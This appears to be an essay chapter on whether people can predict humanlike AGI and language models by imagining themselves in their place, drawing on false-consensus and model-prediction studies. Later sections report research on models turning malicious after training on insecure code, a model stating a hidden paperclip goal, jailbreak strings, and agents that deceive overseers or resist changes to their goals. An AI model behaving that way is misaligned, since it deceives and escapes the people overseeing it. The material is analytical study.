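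| Pay a speeding fine, not contest it (imagined) | 46 | 72 | 52 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70 | 61 | 43 |
| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50 | 64 | 23 |

In every row, the students who made a choice thought it was more common than the other students did. Ross and colleagues used "false consensus" to mean only this difference. People who show it can still underestimate how many others agree with them. For example, the students who preferred to write alone estimated that 67 per cent of students shared their preference, but 80 per cent did.

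Students who refused to wear the board drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who had agreed than about someone who had refused, while those who agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If people judge machines the same way, then when the assistant does something the woman would not have done, she may attribute it to some peculiarity of the assistant before she considers whether her own choice was the unusual one.

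Psychologists took the difference between the two groups' estimates as a sign of faulty reasoning, because two different estimates of the same percentage can't both be right. Dawes pointed out that the groups had different evidence. If one person draws a blue chip from an urn and another draws a red one, they should disagree about how many blue chips it holds until they tell each other what they drew. Across the two boards, students who agreed to wear one estimated on average that 62 per cent would agree, and those who refused estimated 33 per cent. Someone who knew only her own choice should estimate 67 per cent if she agreed and 33 per cent if she refused.

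But the students also knew other things about their peers, so the match could be a coincidence. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tried to separate justified projection from excessive projection. They showed 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry" and "I have very few headaches". The students said whether they agreed with each statement and later estimated what percentage of adults would agree. The inventory's manual gave the true percentages.

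Projection did help the students. The average correlation between a student's estimates and the true percentages was 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement held the student's own answers constant. In other words, the students had almost no accuracy except what they got by projecting, and they didn't get much that way. Students who received no help missed the true figure by 22 percentage points on average. Going by the published percentages, somebody who answered "50 per cent" to all 40 statements would have missed by about 14. (This flatters the constant guess a little, because Krueger and Clement had left out statements that more than 80 or fewer than 20 per cent of adults endorse.)

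The students also projected too much, overestimating agreement more for statements they endorsed than for those they rejected. Krueger and Clement warned some of them about this bias, showed others the correct answer after every estimate, and did both for a third group. Feedback made the estimates somewhat more accurate, but the bias stayed the same size.

In a later experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich board and learned, in stages, that one, three and finally 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed to wear it. By then a student's own preference should hardly have mattered, because changing one of 20 choices moves the estimate from Laplace's rule by less than five percentage points, from 21/22 to 20/22. Yet the estimates of students who would have worn the board and those who would have refused still differed by about 15 points. Another 97 students solved the equivalent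 problem about chips in an urn, and three quarters of them left their estimate at 50 per cent after the first blue chip. So people tend to ignore a single chip, even though it is evidence, and to rely too heavily on their own choice when they have much better evidence. Krueger and Clement concluded that people who have only their own choice to go on can look like good statisticians because these two errors cancel out.

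That makes it unlikely that people project because they have worked out Dawes's argument. The volunteer's dilemma gives another reason to doubt this explanation. In one version that Krueger and colleagues used, a player could volunteer to take one imaginary electric shock. If neither player volunteered, both would get two shocks, and if only one did, the other would get none. Each player would therefore do best by choosing the opposite of what the other chose. Across studies with over 1,000 participants, people still tended to expect the other player to choose as they did.

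The false consensus effect is well established. *False Consensus Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests from 23 studies, which found a highly significant effect of moderate size. It also describes work published between 2021 and 2025 that found the effect in new settings. For example, Furnas and LaPira showed in 2024 that lobbyists, journalists and other unelected members of the political elite tend to think the public agrees with them, even though many of their jobs involve knowing what the public thinks. The effect can be large enough to reveal a person's own answer. In *Reconstructing individual responses to direct questions*, people who said yes to a question and people who said no differed by 1.2 standard deviations in their estimates of how many others would say yes.

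Not all errors about other people come from projection. Molnar and Heintz let people choose between a sure payment and whatever a partner would decide to give them, and inferred from these choices how generous they expected the partner to be. People's predictions followed what they themselves would have given, but overall they also underestimated their partners' generosity. This underestimate fits a general belief that people are selfish better than it fits simulation.

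### When people should project more

Projection improves predictions more when the target resembles the predictor. Hoch (1987) tested this in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* by asking participants to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students, or their own spouse. For each participant, he calculated how much weight on their own attitudes would have given the most accurate predictions.

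Of those who predicted consumers, 63 per cent projected too much, compared with 24 per cent of those who predicted their spouse and 16 per cent of those who predicted their fellow students. Overall, 65 per cent of participants would have predicted better if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Hoch argues that people had trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently, so their own attitudes were often their best guide.

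Krueger and Clement's results seem at odds with this because their first experiment asked undergraduates about adults in general, and a student is not a typical adult. That is closer to Hoch's consumers than to his students. In the formula, q was lower, so people who projected as usual would have projected too much.

Whether people lower q when they ought to therefore matters for any prediction about an AGI, and the evidence is mixed. Krueger and Clement summarise an earlier study by Krueger and Zeiger, which found that people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto the other gender. This suggests that people respond to an obvious group boundary. But Krueger and Clement found that students whose answers were typical of the population projected no more than students whose answers were unusual. The correlation between typicality and projection was 0.003,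 so people apparently don't know how typical they are.

There might be no obvious boundary between a humanlike AGI and a person. If the AGI spoke and worked like a colleague, the woman at the vendor would probably project onto it about as much as onto her colleagues, and whether she was right to do so would depend entirely on how its builders had made it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports that people already project about as much onto a chatbot as onto other people, although they predict people much more accurately.

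### Trying harder, and asking

A defender of simulation could object that projection is only a low-effort form of it. Gordon's predictor tries to become the other person instead of just considering what she herself would do, and perhaps people who make that effort predict more accurately.

Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested whether taking another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately, in 25 experiments published in 2018 as *Perspective Mistaking*. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones and lies from the truth, and predicted which activities their spouse would enjoy and their spouse's opinions on consumer questions. The researchers told some of them to take the other person's perspective. A large majority of people asked beforehand expected this to improve accuracy, but it did not do so consistently.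 Overall it slightly reduced accuracy, though it sometimes made people more confident.

The instruction made people's judgments less egocentric, but what they relied on instead of their own views was no more accurate. This is roughly what one would expect from Hoch's results, since someone who already projects too little onto her spouse will do worse if she projects even less.

These experiments don't show that simulation is useless. The participants who got no instruction may have been simulating anyway, in which case the experiments only compared deliberate simulation with spontaneous simulation. Many of the tasks also had little to do with decisions. Spotting a fake smile depends on knowing what fake smiles look like, and Heal, who limits simulation to mental states that give reasons for one another, wouldn't expect simulation to help with that. The questions about spouses are a fairer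 test of whether people could predict a humanlike AGI by simulating it, but the instruction didn't help with those either.

In the final experiment, people who could ask the other person about their views before predicting them became more accurate, whereas people who only imagined the other's perspective did not. Schroeder likewise recommends conversation as a way to understand other people's minds better. Conversation helps because it gives the predictor information she could not have got by thinking.

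Asking the other person works only if they know the answer and are willing to give it. A husband has little reason to lie about whether he would enjoy a cookery class, but an assistant considering whether to expose a director might well have reasons to keep quiet, and if it were humanlike, those reasons would be familiar. It might also be unable to say what it would do, as people often are. If Stich had asked his students at what price they would sell a lottery ticket, they would have answered sincerely but perhaps wrongly.

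Asking someone who has already been through the experience can be better still. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson, 2009) showed this in two experiments. In the first, with 25 participants, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man predicted more accurately than those who had information about him. In the second, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, with the same result. Both the participants and independent judges believed that information about the event itself would be the better guide.

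These participants were predicting their own reactions, so Goldman's requirement of a shared process was met as fully as it can be. They still did worse than people who relied on a stranger's reaction. The most likely reason is that a profile leaves out most of what makes a date enjoyable or dull, so the women who relied on it imagined a different date from the one they got. The stranger's report was a single case from a person with different tastes, but she had met the actual man.

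The experiments are small and measure feelings rather than choices. But they suggest that a description with little detail could mislead the woman at the vendor even about a mind exactly like hers. Her equivalent of the stranger's report would be a trial run on a second copy of the assistant. She could do the same with a language model.

### How much simulation adds

When a predictor knows how common a choice is, simulation adds little. In Dawes's model it adds nothing, because her own choice is just one more case and tells her nothing beyond the true share. Real people use such information less well than the model assumes, which is why many of Hoch's participants would have predicted better by projecting more. Simulation has also been less accurate than asking the person in every comparison researchers have made, provided that the person has no reason to mislead. But simulation is always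 available, and when nobody has counted and there is nobody to ask, the gain in accuracy from one half to two thirds is worthwhile.

The studies probably understate how well people predict each other in ordinary life, however, because researchers choose questions that divide people. If everyone gives the same answer, there is nothing to measure. Krueger and Clement dropped the statements with the most lopsided responses for this sort of reason, and nobody runs experiments on whether drivers would brake for a child in the road. When 99 per cent of people would do the same thing, a person who predicts others by asking what she would do herself will almost always be right, and will hardly notice that she is making a prediction.

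The value of q matters far more for such decisions. If 99 per cent of people would brake, and the driver is an AGI that shares the relevant human motives with probability q and is otherwise equally likely to brake or not, the chance that it will brake is 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q). That is 99 per cent when q is 1, 94 per cent when q is 0.9, and about 75 per cent when q is 0.5. Going from q = 0 to q = 1 improves the prediction by 49 percentage points here, compared with 17 on a question that divides people. The woman at the vendor might be unsure whether the assistant will go to the auditors, just as she would be about a human bookkeeper. But she would also have to consider whether the assistant might delete the company's records to make the accounts balance, which she would not think to ask about a bookkeeper.

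## How accurately people predict language models

Suppose the assistant with the false invoices is a language model. If premise 4 is right, the woman at the vendor will often mispredict it when she asks what she would do in its place. Several experiments bear on this. In some, people predict what a chatbot will choose when there is no correct answer, and in others they predict which questions a model will get right. People don't predict one another especially well either, so the question is whether they predict models worse than they predict people.

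### Predicting what a chatbot will choose

He and colleagues recruited 300 Americans online in January 2025. Each first made nine decisions about tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They decided how much to bet at given odds, how large a payment would make it worth waiting an extra 30 days, and how much of a sum to give to a stranger. They also played two games with other participants. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other, everyone chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever chose the number closest to two thirds of the average won.

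The same people then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen in these problems. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the participants didn't know which model it was. They read its exact instructions, which were to decide on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of its average choice. In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who instead predicted the average choice of the other participants.

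The table gives average predictions and average choices for seven of the nine problems. The other two were also about sharing money, and the results were similar.

| Problem | Predicted for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Predicted for other people | Other people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling the stake | 36 | 12 | 33 | 31 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 97 | 123 | 84 | 85 |
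| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 282 | 175 | 291 | 296 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 32 | 49 | 24 | 20 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 33 | 64 | 25 | 21 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 51 | 10 | 56 | 55 |
| Guess at two thirds of the average | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

People expected the chatbot to behave much as they did. To measure this, He and colleagues use the formula

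1 − |P − A| / (|P − A| + |P − H|),

where P is the average prediction, A is the chatbot's average choice and H is the participants' own average choice. The result is 1 if people predict the chatbot perfectly, 0 if they predict that it will do exactly what people do, and 0.5 if their prediction is halfway between. When the stranger received double, for example, the participants gave 29 tokens themselves, predicted that the chatbot would give 33, and were far off, since it gave 64. Their prediction was 31 tokens from the chatbot's choice and 4 from their own, so the score is 1 − 31/35, or about 0.1.

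Across the nine problems, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In eight of them, people correctly predicted which way the chatbot would differ from people, for example that it would give more or wait for less, but they predicted at most a fifth of the difference. In the first bet, they got the direction wrong. They staked 32 tokens on average and expected the chatbot to stake more, but it staked 12. The formula still gives 0.15 for that bet because it ignores direction.

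He and colleagues call this tendency anthropomorphic projection and distinguish it from self-projection, which is expecting the chatbot to share one's own particular tastes. In the simplest sharing problem, someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted, a slope of about 0.35. Slopes across the nine problems ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, all clearly above zero. These are probably underestimates, since people's choices are partly noise. When the researchers used related problems to correct for this, every slope they re-estimated went up.

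The participants might have been repeating the numbers they had entered a few minutes earlier. To check, the researchers asked them to predict the chatbot's choice in a sharing problem that nobody had faced, with 200 tokens. Generous people still expected a more generous chatbot, whereas how much someone had bet did little to predict her answer. So people seem to attribute their own generosity to the chatbot, not just their last answer.

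Averaged over the problems, participants' self-projection onto the chatbot was 87 per cent as strong as their projection onto other participants, but their predictions were much less accurate for the chatbot. They expected other participants to give 24 tokens out of 100, and those participants gave 20. They expected the chatbot to give 32, and it gave 49.

This contrast supports premise 4, but it reflects less skill at predicting people than it seems to. If every participant had predicted that others would do what she did, the average prediction would have equalled the average choice, however wrong the individual predictions were. Projection doesn't guarantee an accurate average prediction about a chatbot, as one would expect from Dawes's argument that one's own choice is evidence only about members of the same population.

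Individual participants also predicted the chatbot less accurately than they predicted other people, but the gap was smaller. In the simplest sharing problem, one participant's typical (root-mean-square) error, calculated from the averages and spreads that He and colleagues report, was about 21 tokens for other people and 31 for the chatbot. Across the nine problems, the error was 1.3 to 2.2 times as large for the chatbot. Even this comparison is a little uncertain because the two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age, so the researchers don't emphasise it.

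If people relied heavily on theory-based prediction, those who use chatbots often might have learned to predict them, as people learn the habits of dogs. He and colleagues found no evidence of this. Participants with more experience of AI projected about as much as the others and were no more accurate, and taking longer over a prediction didn't help. But the typical participant used AI tools on two days a week, probably for tasks like drafting emails, which would reveal little about how a chatbot divides money with a stranger. Participants also got no feedback during the experiment. The experiment shows that ordinary use doesn't teach people to predict these choices, but not that they can't learn to.

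GPT-4o also had to answer without first working through the problem, and OpenAI has since released newer models. He and his colleagues think that later models may behave more as people expect, in which case anthropomorphic projection would mislead people less. They expect self-projection to remain a problem for longer, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same chatbot, and at most one of those predictions can be right.

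### Why a better chatbot can leave its user worse off

He and colleagues also worked out how much projection could hurt someone who lets an AI decide for her. Suppose she must choose how much to give to a charity, and the right amount depends on how effective the charity is. She knows how much charities vary in effectiveness but nothing about this one. She can guess, spend time finding out, or hand the decision to an AI without penalty. Her loss is the squared difference between the amount given and the right amount, plus a penalty for any time she spent.

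Suppose a user's guess is typically off by 10, which gives her a loss of 100. The AI knows all about the charity but always gives 21 too much. A user who understood this would never use the AI, because her loss would be 21², or 441. But the user in the model projects, so she expects the AI to be only half as far from human choices as it is, which means an error of 10.5 and a loss of about 110. That is more than she would lose by guessing, so she doesn't use the AI and loses 100 at most.

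The developers now improve the AI so that it gives only 19 too much. She expects it to be off by 9.5, a loss of about 90, so she uses it whenever finding out for herself would mean a larger loss. Her actual loss is 361, so the improvement has made her worse off by making the AI just good enough for her to trust.

When the AI is off by between 10 and 20, using it leaves her worse off than guessing would. Once it is off by less than 10, it beats a guess, but she still uses it too often. If it is off by 9, she expects a loss of about 20, but the real loss is 81, so she is worse off using it whenever finding out for herself would have meant a loss between the two. Her losses from overusing it shrink as the AI improves, and eventually she gains from having it. The stronger her projection, the worse an AI can be and still seem to her better than a guess. The scores in the experiment were closer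 to 0.15 than to 0.5, and a user with a score of 0.15 would prefer the AI to a guess as long as it was off by less than about 67.

Self-projection can leave someone with moderately unusual tastes worse off than someone with very unusual ones. Suppose an AI does exactly what is right for the average user, but a user expects it to go halfway towards her own tastes. If her tastes differ from the average by 21, she decides for herself and loses at most 100. If they differ by 19, she lets the AI decide and loses 361.

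In the model, the user decides once and learns nothing from the result. A real user would presumably stop after a few absurd donations if she noticed them. Mistakes are easy to notice in a donation but harder in a set of accounts.

If a humanlike AGI's choices were close to human choices, its users would avoid the first of these problems, because there would be little difference to underestimate. They would still be prone to self-projection, because their tastes vary and the AGI would have only one set. An AGI that was only partly humanlike could fall in the dangerous middle range, where users trust it because it resembles them and are worse off for it.

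### Predicting what a model will get wrong

People who can solve a hard problem can nearly always solve easier ones of the same kind, so it is reasonable to trust a colleague with an easy problem after watching him solve a hard one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tests what happens when people reason about language models in this way.

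Each person in their survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, ranging from law and literature to puzzles chosen to be hard for language models. Most pairs of questions led nobody to change their estimate, so the researchers focused the survey on pairs that were likely to. They collected 18,972 judgements.

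People revised their estimates predictably. The researchers trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict whether someone would change her mind, given the questions and the result of the model being judged. Shown one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT could tell them apart 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a baseline that used only whether the judged model had answered correctly. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer changed someone's mind 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent. When a model gets an easy question right, people don't raise their estimate of its chances on a hard one, but when it gets the easy question wrong, they lower it, as would be sensible when judging a person.

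Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight real models. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and b is the person's belief that it would. The score thus rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The number α sets how much the doubt matters. With α = 1, it matters equally, which suits someone who will use the model if she thinks it more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, it suits someone who will use the model only if she is 99 per cent sure.

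When the two kinds of mistake counted equally, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At the 99 per cent setting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that stronger models can give people false confidence. But the gap at that setting is small, and the result depends on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models are also several years old.

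The individual failures are more telling than the scores. In each of these cases, people who saw Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, answer one question correctly became more confident about another, which it got wrong:

- It calculated a quantity in an economics problem, then failed at plain arithmetic with a few brackets.
- It kept track of football players who were swapping positions, then failed on an almost identical problem about the same players.
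- It knew what Hume thought morality was based on, then couldn't tell whether stabbing someone was worse than taking away a child's games.

A person who has one ability usually has related ones, and people seem to expect the same of AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier experiment on AI agents, found that people expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it. According to He and colleagues' summary, Dreyfuss and Raux reached a related conclusion in 2024, that people apply their ideas of what is difficult for a human to language models, although those ideas don't fit.

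Simulation would produce this failure. The easiest way to judge which of two questions is harder is to consider how hard you find them yourself. This usually gives the right answer about other people, because they also learned arithmetic before calculus. The woman at the vendor would make the same mistake if she reasoned that an assistant that can explain tax law will surely notice when two bank account numbers match. But the experiments don't show that people are simulating, because people could equally be applying a theory about how human abilities go together.

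A person might predict a model better by asking it to explain itself, since talking to people helps us predict them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with the model's answer. They then predicted its answer to an altered version, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Later they predicted again after reading the model's explanation of its original answer.

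With the explanation, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth count the rise in accuracy as a gain and point out that a study of this size can't reliably detect small effects. Even if the gain is real, it is small compared with the rise in confidence.

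Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the question. When they changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", the volunteers were right more than 80 per cent of the time, mostly because the model gave the same answer as before and they expected it to. When the new question reversed an assumption of the old one, they were right 36 per cent of the time without the explanation and 40 per cent with it, both worse than random guessing. The volunteers' written reasons suggest that the explanations helped so little because they often didn't state a rule that also determined the answer to the new question. Sometimes a volunteer abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation.

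People's explanations can mislead too. The students who misjudged their own lottery behaviour might also have explained it wrongly if asked. Hong and Roth had no human target for comparison, so their result doesn't show that explanations from people would have been more useful. A fluent explanation in ordinary language is easy to treat as a person's reasons, which may be why the explanations raised confidence so much.

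### Predicting the character

Defenders of anthropomorphic reasoning can reply that the participants in these experiments imagined the wrong thing. Participants in the study by He and colleagues seem to have asked what they themselves would do with the tokens. According to Marks and colleagues' account, they should have asked what the Assistant, the character the network portrays, would do. That would be like predicting Mr Tees by imagining being him, rather than imagining oneself at the airport.

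The best evidence for this reply comes from how training changes a model. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then began to say, in conversations unrelated to code, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. This is easier to understand if one asks what sort of person would slip security holes into a stranger's software without mentioning it than if one thinks of the model as a program that has picked up a bad habit. Training on the code makes the Assistant more like that sort of person, who might well have other unpleasant wishes.

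A variation on the experiment strengthens the case. When the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code does not make the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children. A child who is praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but one who is praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. A parent would expect this difference, but someone who looked only at the code would have no reason to.

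Wang and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, looked inside GPT-4o for the patterns of activity behind this kind of malice. The pattern that controlled it most strongly also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. This suggests that the training brought out a type of character that the network had already learned.

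Some mistakes fit the account too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. People also decide badly when they panic, so anyone who took the panic at face value would have predicted the bad play. Premise 4 therefore holds for many of a model's mistakes, but not all of them.

However, Marks and colleagues mostly explain results that other researchers had already found, and they call it surprising that training a model on insecure code made it malicious. An explanation can fit a result without having helped anyone predict it. A fair test would ask people who reason about the character to predict results before seeing them, and compare their accuracy with that of people who don't.

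GPT-4o's choices in the token experiment show why the order matters. Someone who imagined a scrupulously fair assistant would have correctly predicted that it would share money about equally. She would then have been wrong about the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated only a tenth of the time. She might also have wondered why an assistant acting for a busy user would give half of his money to a stranger, which few human assistants would dare to do. With hindsight she could describe a character who fits everything, perhaps a polite person who has studied game theory. But with enough freedom to choose the character, she could do the same for almost any set of choices. (The two options in the dilemma were only letters, so GPT-4o may simply have leaned towards one of them.)

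Reasoning about a character can also be theory-based prediction rather than simulation. For example, someone who asks what sort of person would write insecure code draws on general beliefs about which traits go together.

Sometimes the relevant character isn't human. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it by saying that the goal was making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training had given the model such a goal, and suppose that it drew on stories in which AIs have one. They also cite evidence that the internal patterns active when a model talks to users include ones for chatbots such as Alexa and for video game characters. The woman at the vendor couldn't predict the paperclip answer by imagining herself in the assistant's place, but she could if she had read the same stories.

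She would also need to know which character she was dealing with. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the Assistant weird and claims that the major companies other than Anthropic have made almost no effort to give it a coherent personality. According to the post, they specified that it should be cheerful, helpful, truthful and unwilling to embarrass the company, and left the network to infer what kind of person behaves like that. If this is right, there may be no definite answer for a predictor to find by imagining what the character would do in a situation its makers never considered.

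Models don't always choose goals as people do, even though the reply is supposed to be strongest on motives. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions, guesses the recipe and finds out whether the guess was right. Players aren't told which potion to try or rewarded for learning recipes. The game ends with a surprise test on all six.

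People varied a lot, but they tended to learn the recipes one at a time and then cycle through them for practice. GPT-5 tended to find something that worked and repeat it, so it did better than people during the game but worse on the surprise test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Three of the five models, unlike people, favoured whichever potion was listed first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most humanlike, though its runs varied less than people's games did. Neither telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act as human participants nor asking models to reason step by step before choosing a potion made much difference. For every model, a run typically differed more from its closest human match than a person did from theirs.

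Molinaro and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the models, and a game about potions isn't a moral decision. Marks and colleagues could also attribute some of the differences to limited ability, as they do with arithmetic. But someone who played the game to learn all the recipes, and expected GPT-5 to try to do the same, would usually have been wrong about what it would do next. People and models therefore differ in what they pursue when nobody gives them a goal, as well as in the mistakes they make.

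### Predicting from the training

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers rely too much on treating language models as people. They credit the habit with useful inventions, including prompts that make a model work through a problem in steps, but want researchers to use other approaches alongside it.

One alternative they recommend, from McCoy and colleagues, is to start from the problem the system was trained to solve. Because language models first learn to continue text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on tasks and answers that are common in their training text than on rarer ones. They found that even o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, did worse on the rarer ones. This is theory-based prediction with a theory made for language models. Imagining oneself in the model's place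 helps little here, because people can't judge how often a task appeared in the training text from how hard it seems to them. Tests designed for people tend to miss this weakness for the same reason.

Ibrahim and Cheng are also wary of reading intentions into what a model writes. If a model produces false statements, researchers may say it is deceiving someone, when it may only be playing a role that the prompt suggested. They are closer to Marks and colleagues here than they first appear, since both groups think it safer to talk about a character that the network portrays than about the network's wishes, and both expect the character to depend on the training data.

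Marks and colleagues disagree more with Ibrahim and Cheng about signs of feeling. In some tests, researchers treat reluctance or discomfort in a model's writing as a clue to whether it will secretly resist its training. Ibrahim and Cheng object that developers often train models to sound like people, so a model may express discomfort only because of that training. For Marks and colleagues, the discomfort is evidence about the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the model does. To settle this, researchers would have to check whether models that express reluctance are later more likely to resist. People can also say they are reluctant and then comply, so the fair comparison would again be with people.

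Ibrahim and Cheng argue mainly from examples in which a method with no human counterpart improved a model or a test, such as letting a model process text as raw bytes instead of pieces of words. This evidence doesn't settle whether imagining a person helps people predict a model, because someone can build a better system by ignoring its resemblance to people and still predict it well by imagining a person.

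Reasoning about the character works better for predicting dispositions, such as whether a model that refuses one harmful request will refuse a similar one, or how a course of training will affect its conduct in general. Reasoning about the training works better for predicting where a model's abilities will fail and how it will respond to influences that wouldn't move a person. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting the author drunk, so that he writes the character badly. Nobody would have found those strings by imagining a human employee, because adding meaningless words to a request wouldn't persuade an employee to help with a crime.

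The woman at the vendor could use both approaches. If the assistant is a language model, she can probably trust her feeling that it will disapprove of the fraud once it has recognised it, because almost any honest character would. She shouldn't assume it will connect the supplier's bank details with the director's just because she would find that easy. She also can't tell by imagining herself in its place whether it would drop the matter if the director rephrased his instructions.

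## Which parts of a human mind the AGI would need to share

According to premise 3, a humanlike AGI would share the machinery behind people's decisions. But an AGI could resemble a person in its learning algorithm, its innate drives or the kind of life it has led, and it could have any of these likenesses without the others. The woman at the vendor shares all three with her colleagues, so her success in predicting them doesn't show which likeness she was relying on.

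### Algorithm, drives and experience

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports Byrnes's rough estimate that 96 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. Copying all of that part would not determine what the AGI wants, which depends on the prewired circuits.

Drives are part of the process that has to match between the predictor and the AGI, as well as inputs to it. Goldman's predictor feeds pretend beliefs and desires into her own decision-making, so if she knows the AGI wants paperclips, she can pretend to want them too. But an assistant that comes across false invoices has to form an attitude to something new, and in a person the drives produce that attitude. When the woman imagines finding the invoices, her own drives make her uneasy without any pretending. If the AGI's drives are different, she will credit it with an unease it doesn't have, and she won't be able to tell from the exercise that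 she is wrong.

Experience matters too, but less than people tend to hope. Byrnes's simplified formula is that suitable innate social drives plus suitable life experience would give an AGI prosocial goals. People often suggest raising the AGI in a loving human family, without building in the drives. Byrnes answers that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm boundaries, and that the stories often end with someone being maimed. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the paperclip maximiser, which would still want paperclips however kindly it was raised. Children who become kind when treated kindly, and teenagers who hold a grudge when humiliated, have something in them that produces those responses. Programmers would have to build either response into an AGI on purpose.

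People with similar drives can also end up with different values. Byrnes notes that people who grow up in very different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, and that extreme deprivation, as in Romania's orphanages, does lasting harm. Still, he thinks the best first approximation is to ignore the AGI's childhood. Adults who move to a distant city often find that other habits and beliefs suit them better than their parents' did. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so in the long run its behaviour would depend on its drives and the world it worked in. But he adds that an AGI might take irreversible actions early, and that it might fix its youthful desires in place before experience could change them, since code is easier to alter than a brain.

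Experience is the easiest of the three differences for the woman at the vendor to allow for. If a colleague grew up in a country where most people don't trust the police, she can learn that and take it into account when she imagines his position, but she can't do the same with a drive she has never had.

### The drive that people can't imagine lacking

Byrnes thinks that one social drive, which he calls Approval Reward, shapes human behaviour so thoroughly that people hardly notice it. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) sets out its consequences. Suppose you are talking to Zoe, and you are paying attention to each other. You feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems annoyed. The reaction then spreads to occasions when Zoe isn't there and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes thinks this is how people come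 to take pride in following rules when nobody is watching, and to shun those who break them.

Byrnes's claim that this drive comes from particular cells in the hypothalamus is a hypothesis, and his evidence in the post is mostly everyday examples, though they are good ones. He thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car gets most of her reward right away, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends how it is going, even though she seems to be putting up with something unpleasant for a later reward. People are so used to plans of this kind that they distrust any other. If a man says he took a highly paid job to give the money away, many listeners assume he wanted the salary.

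An ordinary reward wouldn't have the same effect as Approval Reward. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be seen following rules and willing to deceive her about everything else. She rewards only what she sees the robot do, whereas Approval Reward depends on what a person is thinking, so someone who plans a shabby act feels bad about it before anybody could find out.

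The woman at the vendor would probably mispredict an assistant that lacked this drive, and on points she would think too obvious to check. She might expect it to put off an awkward conversation, or to lose heart during months of tedious preparation that nobody admired. She might also expect that a serious talk could change what it cares about, since people usually accept that their values will change over the years and often welcome it. Byrnes argues that an agent whose desires all concern outcomes in the world will want to keep those desires, because losing them would make the outcomes less likely.

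### One fraud, four systems

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes three ways of reaching human-level AI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the principles of the human brain, or emulating a whole brain. Engineers taking the brain-like route could either copy human social drives or write their own reward. The assistant that might find the false invoices could be any of these or, for comparison, a language model.

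| System | Learning algorithm | Innate drives | Life experience |
|---|---|---|---|
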